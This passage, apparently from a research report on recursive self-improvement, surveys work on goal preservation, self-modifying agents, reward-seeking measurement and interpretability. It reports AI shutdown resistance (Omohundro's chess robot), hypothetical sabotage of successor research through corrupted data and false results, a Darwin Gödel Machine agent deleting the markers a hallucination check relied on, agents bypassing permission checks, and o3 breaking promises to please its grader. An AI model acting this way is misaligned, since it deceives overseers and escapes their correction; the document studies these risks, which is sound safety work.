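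A program can refer to its own code without holding a second full copy of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem in 1938 that lets programmers write programs that reconstruct their complete code and then compute with it. This answers Yampolskiy's objection that a system would need all of its memory to model itself and would have none left for the result. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine. They prove that the construction is equivalent, in a defined sense, to a Gödel machine, and that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. Like Rice's theorem, the second result leaves open whether particular changes can be proved to be improvements.

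Zhang and colleagues then review experiments on language models and find only "quasi-introspection". Models can report on and monitor some of what they do, but no experiment has shown that they have complete access to their own workings. The paper treats the claim that present models fall short of the threshold as a judgement about how the models are built, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

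The introspection threshold may matter less for an AI company than for a model working alone. If the system that improves is the whole company, its AI agents can read a model's code and all its parameters, and can train and test a successor without being able to simulate themselves. This process could continue below the threshold as long as the tests reliably identified improvements. Its safety would then depend on the tests, because no human or AI can yet deduce from a network's parameters how it will behave in every situation.

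## Whether goals and safe behaviour survive repeated improvement

If nobody can prove that a successor will behave well, its good behaviour has to be preserved in some other way. The AI might preserve it, since an agent with a goal has a reason to pass that goal on to whatever it builds. Otherwise, it depends on whether tests during the improvement process catch faults before they spread. The theory behind the first possibility is well developed but fits today's AI poorly. The evidence on the second is discouraging, though it comes mostly from small agents that modify themselves.

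### Why an agent would keep its goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. It assumes that an AI's goals will come to take the form of a utility function, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep paying to travel in a circle. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies.

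This agent would judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If someone gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against everything it now values, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. He describes three exceptions in which an agent might change its goals. Its utility function could reward it for having a different utility function. The function could take up so much memory that the agent would benefit from deleting unused parts. Or the agent could gain an advantage in a conflict by adopting a desire for revenge and letting its opponents see it.

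Like the Gödel machine, such an agent would protect bad goals just as strongly as good ones. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't play chess once it was off. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found where it fails. In their model, each action can also install a new utility function or a new policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The agent picks the action with the highest value:

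value of an action = expected value of (u + γ · value of what follows)

Here u is the utility of the next step, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Whether the agent keeps its goals depends on how it calculates the value of later steps.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. If it earns 0.6 per step by playing and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its future is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the command, the new utility function would value the future at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an agent that scores its future with its future utility function submits the command. An agent that uses its present function does not, because the altered agent would no longer have a reason to play chess, and its future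 might then be worth almost nothing by the present function.

The agent must also foresee how a modification would affect its later choices. If it assumes that it will keep choosing as before, it may change itself by accident, much as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent can still adopt useful changes, such as faster code that chooses the same actions.

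"Harmless" in this result means that the goal stays the same, whatever the goal is. The proof assumes an agent that always finds its best action and can consult its own utility function, and neither is true of a trained language model. It also covers only changes that the agent chooses, so it doesn't rule out goal changes that can occur when a company trains a new model.

### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

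Building a more capable AI is also a risk for an AI that wants to preserve its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib accepts the usual case for AI risk and applies it to AI systems instead of people. He argues that an AI unable to align its successor would have good reason not to build one.

His main example is an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips. It learned to value bending metal, which was correlated with the reward during training. Suppose it now trains a better successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the developers' measure, but it is a powerful competitor to the first AI for metal. Reusing the reward therefore doesn't reproduce the first AI's goal. The first AI can't copy the goal directly either, because training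 has spread it across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

Researchers saw this kind of mismatch in an experiment that Salib describes. An AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Salib expects an AI to acquire three abilities in this order: recognising this risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI. He reasons that almost anyone can grasp the risk, few people can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. The first AI able to improve itself would therefore recognise the risk but be unable to align the improved version. He predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

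The argument applies only to an AI with stable goals that it would defend. Salib accepts this limit in a footnote, where he says that people might use tool-like AIs, with no model of their own goals, to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger. A language model that writes training code because an engineer asked for it may be closer to such a tool than to the paper-clip maker.

The danger of building a misaligned successor must also outweigh the benefit of building an aligned one. Suppose that an aligned successor would achieve ten times as much of the AI's goal as the AI could alone, and a misaligned one would achieve none of it. An AI that maximises its expected achievement should then build the successor whenever the chance of alignment is above 10%. Salib's case is strongest for goals that refer to the AI itself, such as personally bending as much metal as possible, because even an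 exact copy would then be a rival. He thinks such goals are likely, since training usually rewards a system only for what that system does. But a model could also learn the goal of getting a user's question answered well, whichever system answers it.

Finally, Salib's prediction applies only if AIs have a say in whether to train a successor, and at present their developers decide. GPT-4 could already explain the risk when Salib wrote in 2024. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, so being able to explain the risk has not kept models from working on their successors. This doesn't refute Salib, who warns that people may push AI past human level themselves, but his argument gives little reason to expect a pause at an AI company.

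If Salib is right about the motive, the result could be worse than a pause. He suggests that AIs might stop people from building better models by corrupting data, adding bugs and producing false results that lead to dead ends. This would slow RSI, but only because the AIs were deceiving the people who rely on them.

Experiments on AI agents that improve only their tools, notes and instructions show that their behaviour can change a great deal, even though their neural networks, and whatever goals those networks have, stay the same. There was no sign that anyone, human or AI, intended these changes.

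### How a fault enters, persists and grows

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain such changes with three ideas from biology. Variation produces candidate updates, selection determines which ones the system keeps, and inheritance carries their effects into later versions.

One paper compares two coding agents that both discover they can complete a task by bypassing a permission check. The first agent uses this workaround once and keeps no record. The second stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later work. If developers then train a new model on records of that work, the model may learn the workaround too. Deleting the original record would then not remove the workaround, because the stored skill and the new model don't depend on that record.

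An agent can introduce the fault without an attacker or bad intent if it summarises a successful strategy but leaves out the conditions that made it safe. For instance, a robot that learns a fast reaching movement in an empty room may later use it next to a person.

Selection can make faults more common than they were among the proposals. Gong and colleagues describe two equally likely updates that lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time. Choosing between them at random gives an average rate of 20%, but if the riskier update always scores better on the task, selection raises the rate to 30%. The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one proposal in ten contains an unsafe shortcut, and proposals with a shortcut always score best. A system that picks the best of eight proposals will then adopt a shortcut in 57% of rounds, since the chance that none of the eight contains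 one is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Faults do the most damage when they affect the procedure for making and approving updates. An unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but a change that lets new skills skip the security check affects every skill the system adopts afterwards. Updates that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. One might let an assistant read a user's medical records, and another might let it send routine emails without asking. With both, the assistant could include medical details in an email the user never approved. Gong and colleagues list the safety of such combinations as an open problem.

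### A small model of survival and repair

If lost safety properties are not restored, a small chance of loss in each round of improvement becomes a large one over many rounds. For example, if a system's practice of asking for permission before deleting files survives each round with probability 0.99, and is never restored once lost, it survives 50 rounds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

A safety property has a 95% chance of lasting 50 rounds of improvement only if its chance of failing in each round is about 0.1% or less. Showing by experiment that the failure rate is this low, with the usual 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 rounds without a failure.

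Now suppose that developers look for faults and repair them. Let f be the share of safety properties that are broken. In each round, a sound property breaks with probability a, and developers find and repair a broken one with probability b:

new f = f + a(1 − f) − b·f

The share stops changing when as many properties break as developers repair, which happens at

f = a / (a + b)

If faults arise at 1% a round and developers repair 9% of them a round, the faulty share settles at 10%. With the same 1% rate of new faults, other repair rates give very different results:

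| Faults repaired per round | Faulty share after 50 rounds | Faulty share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 100% |
| 1% | 32% | 50% |
| 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 49% | 2% | 2% |

Even a 10% failure rate may be too high. If safety requires twenty independent properties to hold, and each fails 10% of the time, all twenty hold only about 12% of the time.

The formula also assumes that faults don't cause other faults, but inherited faults often will. Suppose the chance of a sound property breaking is 1% plus 12% of the share already broken. If the repair rate stays at 9%, the faulty share settles at about 38% instead of 10%, because while faults are rare, each one is more likely to cause another than to be repaired. A fault that damages the tests would also lower the repair rate, which would raise the faulty share further.

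As with Anthropic's monitors, developers can't work out the repair rate from the faults they caught. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment that could help. Researchers introduce a known fault, let the system build on it for several rounds and then remove the original source. They test whether the fault is still there, attempt a repair, and let the system keep improving to see whether the fault comes back. They also compare the evolving system with a frozen copy on the same tests to measure how often new faults arise.

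### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known self-modifying agent made real improvements, but it also produced a fault that scored better than an honest solution. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs of the original Gödel machine with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and code that lets the model run commands and edit files.

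In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads its test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, creating a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent. Some low-scoring agents are ancestors of the best ones.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. So the improved agents seemed to be better at making further improvements.

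In a second experiment, the goal was to fix a fault in the language model. During long sessions, it sometimes wrote out a tool's result, such as a list of passed tests, without having used the tool. The researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the model was imitating tool use.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, which included deleting invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers the check looked for, despite instructions not to change them. The model could then go on inventing results without being detected. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

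A system that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded the honest agent and built on the one that cheated. The researchers found the problem because the change was short and readable. In terms of the model above, people did the repair. It is unclear how well this would work if an AI company's agents made thousands of larger changes a day.

The researchers saw no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. But in the main experiment they scored the agents only on programming, so selection did not favour agents that kept their safeguards. They warn that such a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its tests leave out safety.

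### Agents that learn from their own experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of agents before and after they improved themselves in four different ways.

A coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned to memory. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this and 54.4% when it could read the saved strategies, although the underlying language model had not changed.

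A program spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise the steps of a coding task. The resulting workflow makes three attempts and combines them into a final answer. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this workflow looks harmless. When the attempts included both a mock-up of a malicious program and a working version, the final step tended to select the more complete one.

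Agents based on eight models wrote tools for simple tasks and then reused them where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. This shows that the agents write insecure tools, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how much self-improvement contributed to the unsafe outcomes.

Some models generated their own practice problems and trained on their solutions. Every model tested became less safe, although the researchers note that training on data with no harmful content could have this effect.

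Safety declined gradually in the self-trained models, over 200 training steps, but suddenly in a customer-service agent with a memory, which was stable until about round 60. Shortly before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues tracked this agent with only ten test questions, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. But such a sudden change doesn't fit a model with a constant fault rate, and fifty stable rounds would have been a poor guide to the next ten. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a similar "tipping" process, in which small losses of alignment build up to a threshold and then lead to a collapse.

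Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that learning from harmless tasks can make agents less safe. They let agents based on seven models collect experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. In a web test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests before it had any experience and 50% afterwards, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 23%. All seven models became less safe on all three sets of tests.

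The content of the stored experience caused this, rather than the distraction of a longer prompt. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful requests, almost the same as at the start. The experience consisted of ways to get things done, and it made the agents more inclined to act. Retrieving more of it at once made them even less safe.

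Some of the decline in safety is a side effect of greater competence. Zhao and colleagues found that in some cases where experience turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one, the agent had previously tried the harmful task and failed, and experience had taught it the right output format. This explained 18% to 39% of the safe-to-unsafe changes in the household tests, depending on the model, and at most 17% in the web tests. These agents did become more dangerous, even though they had not been refusing the task before.

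When the agents kept learning during use, they became less safe early on and did not recover. Experience of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also led the agents to refuse harmless ones.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) traced faults from the update that caused them to the task where they did harm. Its agents were personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, and financial and health records. Each agent first did a series of ordinary tasks and could update its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switched the updates off and compared each agent with a copy that had never changed. One agent had written a tool that removed private details from documents only when asked, though it should have done so by default.

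The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also broke a safety rule in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins never did. This safety gap overstates the usual effect, because the researchers had searched for tasks in which the evolved agent failed and its twin stayed safe. Across all 3,435 task versions they tried during the search, the evolved agents failed 32% of the time and the twins 24%. That comparison is fairer, although the search influenced those versions too.

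### How much the repairs recovered

The same experiments give some idea of how well people can repair a fault once they know about it. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references, not rules, and added a safety reminder to the step that combined the three attempts. The last column shows the share of the lost safety that these repairs restored.

| What the agent had changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair | Loss recovered |
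|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory | Harmful shortcuts taken in service, sales, medicine and finance | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

These were quick first attempts, and better methods may recover more. But the researchers already knew what had gone wrong. Developers must first find the fault, so the repair rate in the model is lower than the success rate of a repair.

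Das and colleagues tested a monitor that read the written reasoning of agents based on the model Kimi K2.5 and looked for risks that the agents had noticed or created but not dealt with. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs, or 71%, and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. When the fault was in a tool, it caught only 55%, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool causes harm. Stopping a harmful output also doesn't remove the update that caused it, so even with a perfect monitor of this kind, someone would still have to trace and remove that update.

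### From small agents to an AI laboratory

Most of these agents kept the same language model, and their faults were in files that a person could read and delete. Without any stored memories, the models in the refund experiment and similar cases made none of the unsafe choices. A laboratory that trains new models can't simply delete a fault. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, the share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. One possible explanation, from the 2026 survey, is that safety training affects small parts of a network that later training easily disrupts, so alignment would wear away faster than ability. The experiments with fixed models therefore probably make repair look easier than it would be for a laboratory that trains new ones.

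In other respects, these studies may make the problem look worse than it is. The agents mostly kept whatever helped with the task, whereas an AI company also tests for safety and gives each new model safety training. A model trained from scratch also doesn't start from its predecessor's parameters, so some faults disappear between generations.

Some traits can pass to a new model through the data, code and tests that the old model helped to produce. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides indirect evidence that this can happen through code. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved the improved agent's code to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original code. Harmful features in the code could also remain useable after the model is replaced. For data, Gong and colleagues point to research in which one model passed a trait to another through training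 data that did not visibly express it.

The small agents also modify less of the AI development process than an AI company does. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues classify nearly all current self-improving language models as weak recursive self-improvement (RSI), which improves performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its agents but not the rules for choosing among them. At an AI company, AI also works on training methods and evaluations, where a fault could affect everything that comes later.

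The experiments show that useful-looking updates can make an agent less safe without any attacker. This happened with models from several companies and with several kinds of update. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere, because a fault rate measured on a personal assistant can't be applied to a new generation of frontier models. It is also unclear what should count as a round of improvement, since a company trains few major models a year but makes many changes to code and data in between. To measure its own fault rate, a company could keep a second branch of development that leaves out the changes made by AI, and run the same safety tests on both.

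## Theories of training and the study of a model's internals

In the experiments with small agents, most faults were in files that a person could read. Training a new model instead produces billions of numbers, and developers learn how the model behaves mainly by testing it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, has made such tests its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", according to its *Apollo Update May 2026*.

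A theory of training could let developers predict a successor's behaviour from its training plan. Without one, they could study the finished model's internal computations to work out what it would do in untested situations. Researchers made progress on both in 2026, but they can still explain parts of a model much better than they can predict what the whole model will do.

### How training selects traits

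In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program or another AI model) scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers had mostly discussed these pressures in qualitative terms. The team verified the framework on several RL pipelines.

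A simple case shows what such a pressure is. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts show some trait, such as double-checking the answer. These attempts earn an average reward of R₁ and the others earn R₀, so the overall average is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. Training shifts the odds of the trait in whichever direction raises this average. The push on the logarithm of the odds is proportional to

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

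This is a textbook result for a single trait, which is much simpler than a real model with many connected traits. If attempts with the trait earn a reward of 0.8 and the others earn 0.6, the push is zero when no attempts show the trait, about 0.002 when 1% do, and 0.05 when half do. A rare but useful trait therefore spreads slowly at first and much faster later, so a low rate early in a run is weak evidence that it will stay low.

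The formula also shows why rewards can't separate some good models from bad ones. If the grader judges every case correctly, a model that values honesty and a model that is honest only because graders reward it will earn the same reward. R₁ − R₀ is then zero, and training doesn't directly favour either model. If the grader is wrong in 2% of tasks, and the second model gains a full point each time by giving the answer the grader wrongly rewards, the difference becomes 0.02 in favour of the second model.

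The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In an invented example of this, a model starts with a weight of 1 on its ordinary way of working, 0.01 on a trick that works in only one environment, and 0.0001 on reasoning about what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. Each training step multiplies the weight of any shortcut that works in that step's environment by 1.1.

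After 100 steps in a single environment, the trick has a weight of 138 and reasoning about the grader has a weight of 1.4. The model uses the trick in 98% of its attempts and reasons about the grader in 1%. If the same 100 steps are divided equally among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only ten steps and reaches a weight of 0.026. Reasoning about the grader benefits from all 100 steps and again reaches 1.4, but the model now uses it in 57% of its attempts.

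*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a separate toy model, found a scaling law for this effect. It reports that reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still win if the training is varied enough. When starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is roughly a straight line, so offsetting each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

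This would be awkward for developers, who usually add variety to training to remove narrow bad habits. But the argument applies to anything that transfers between environments. Arithmetic and careful reading help with almost every task, and a real wish to do what the user wants might too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several similar motivations about as plausible, and that these carry different risks. Developers who add variety to training may therefore have reason to expect a general strategy without knowing which one.

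The pressure at one moment is also not enough for a forecast, because R₁ and R₀ change as the model learns. Predicting the end of a run requires knowing how much reward later versions of the model would receive with and without the trait, and those versions do not exist yet. Small runs could provide estimates if the same traits appear in them.

### Which side o3 took

Developers need to be able to measure reward-seeking before they can predict it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one RL run without safety training.

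They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

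gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate of the style when the users want it

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties must conflict because, in early trials with only one party, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing, so nobody could tell whom the models were trying to please.

The researchers repeated this for three coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other parties grew from the early to the late versions. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

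In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. This time, the documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about whether finishing the task matters more than honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
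|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it had read any documents, so by default that version behaved much as if the grader cared only about finishing. The 9% depended on a belief about the grader that the same method could reverse, so it doesn't by itself show that honesty training succeeded. The gap also grew on a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

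To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models, each to please a known party, and tried to identify that party. This worked for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership. The model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

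The o3 result fits the idea that RL encourages reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety, because the late version had simply received more training. It also comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji, a student on an AI safety course, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect.

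It is hard to know how much the Olmo result counts against the theory, partly because Olmo's RL run was probably far smaller than o3's. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that finding nothing on an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the set-up was poor.

### Singular learning theory

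Trait selection starts from a given set of possible traits. Singular learning theory, which grew out of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work, concerns which of the many possible solutions a network will settle on. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is.

Some small random changes to a trained network's parameters leave its average error within a small amount ε of its original value. The volume of parameter settings that meet this condition shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1 and cuts it about a thousandfold if λ is 10. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that it needs few parameters to be set precisely, and a great many settings produce it.

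The theory combines fit and complexity into one score, where lower is better:

score = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average error. Suppose that a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 169 and the complex one 395, and the lower score is better. With 10,000 examples, the scores are 1,092 and 961, so the complex solution is now better. The order reverses at about 7,100 examples. Learning should therefore proceed in stages, with sudden shifts from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

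Researchers have extended this theory to RL and confirmed the prediction in agents that move around a gridworld, a simple map of squares. As the agents trained, their shortfall from the best possible reward dropped in steps, and λ rose in steps at the same points. This is a success for a mathematical theory of training, though the agents are tiny compared with a language model.

The most interesting case for safety is when two solutions fit the training data equally well, and the one with the lower λ has the better score. In principle, developers could then use the theory to predict whether training is more likely to produce a model that values honesty or one that tracks the grader. To do this before a run, they would need the λ of each solution. But researchers estimate λ by sampling parameter settings around a solution that training has already reached, and nobody knows how to calculate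 it for "values honesty" in a model that does not exist yet.

The core theorems also describe an idealised learner that weighs every possible parameter setting, whereas real training follows a single path through them and can get stuck. Because λ is a single number, two solutions with very different aims can have the same λ. A newer technique measures how an agent's internal structure responds to small changes in its starting position, its reward or the rules of its environment. This could show more about what the agent has learned, but the published demonstration for RL also uses a gridworld.

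### Towards a general theory

A general theory of deep learning would start with a network's design, data and training method, and derive what the network will learn. Scaling laws do this for the average error. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of regularity, in how RL changes the large tables of numbers inside a language model. For each table, the researchers kept only the most important component of the change, which one column and one row of numbers can describe. This recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The component also changed along a nearly straight line during training, which suggests that developers could estimate the later part of a run from the earlier part.

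That would be useful for planning, but the 99% refers to performance on reasoning tasks. Suppose a model learns to break a promise in one task out of a thousand. Leaving out the part of the change that causes this would hardly affect the model's test scores, so an account that explains nearly all of its performance can still miss the broken promises.

Other researchers have started to predict preferences directly. They use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue in a new environment, then compare the prediction with what it does. This is much closer to what developers of successor systems need. Recursive self-improvement makes such predictions especially hard, because AI systems that do AI research will change the training methods. A formula fitted to this year's methods may not apply to next year's, and a general theory would have to let researchers predict when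 such a formula will stop applying.

### The dispute over single neurons

If no theory can predict what a training run will produce, developers have to examine the result. They can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that this text is becoming weaker evidence. It can also leave out relevant parts of the model's reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

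Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a small unit that calculates one number for each piece of text. The neuron multiplies a fixed pattern by that number and adds the result to the model's running calculation. A language model has hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. If each did one recognisable job, researchers could list the jobs and study how the neurons work together.

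For years most of the field thought that understanding a network's internals was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the neurons' mixed activity into a much larger set of features that each correspond more closely to a single concept.

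In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original evidence for superposition. He now thinks that Inception v1 was hard to read because of ordinary design problems. When he retrained it with an improved architecture but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

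Cammarata estimates in an essay that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative directions separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some neurons can seem to mix unrelated things if one looks only at the finished model, because their one job broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on where one draws the line between one job and several.

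Other groups have found evidence that supports the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one based on a sparse autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

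This partly resolves the dispute, since a neuron can have a messy set of triggers and still have a clear effect. But people may still be unable to understand a model whose individual parts are clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear label, nobody can follow 286,000 of them for each fragment of a long answer without extensive automation.

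Critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that it changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist, called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because Cammarata counts neurons with one main function, while Hilton is describing how much of the whole computation anyone can explain.

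### From neurons to behaviour

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) proposes the sensible standard that an explanation of a model should predict its behaviour in new situations better than reading the prompt would. The post suggests testing explanations on nonsense text, malicious requests and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot.

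Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, meet part of this standard for single neurons. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another AI used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
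- The researchers switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions. In the range where the neurons fire strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- An AI used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is the most impressive, because the text was new and the prediction could easily have failed. The first test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction will pick about 50 false alarms for every correct passage.

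All three tests concern what a single neuron does, but developers want to know what the whole model will do, such as whether a successor will keep a promise when nobody is checking. That behavior depends on thousands of neurons and on how the rest of the model combines their effects. Even if each simulated neuron were 99% accurate, the errors could add up or cancel out, and nobody has a formula that predicts which.

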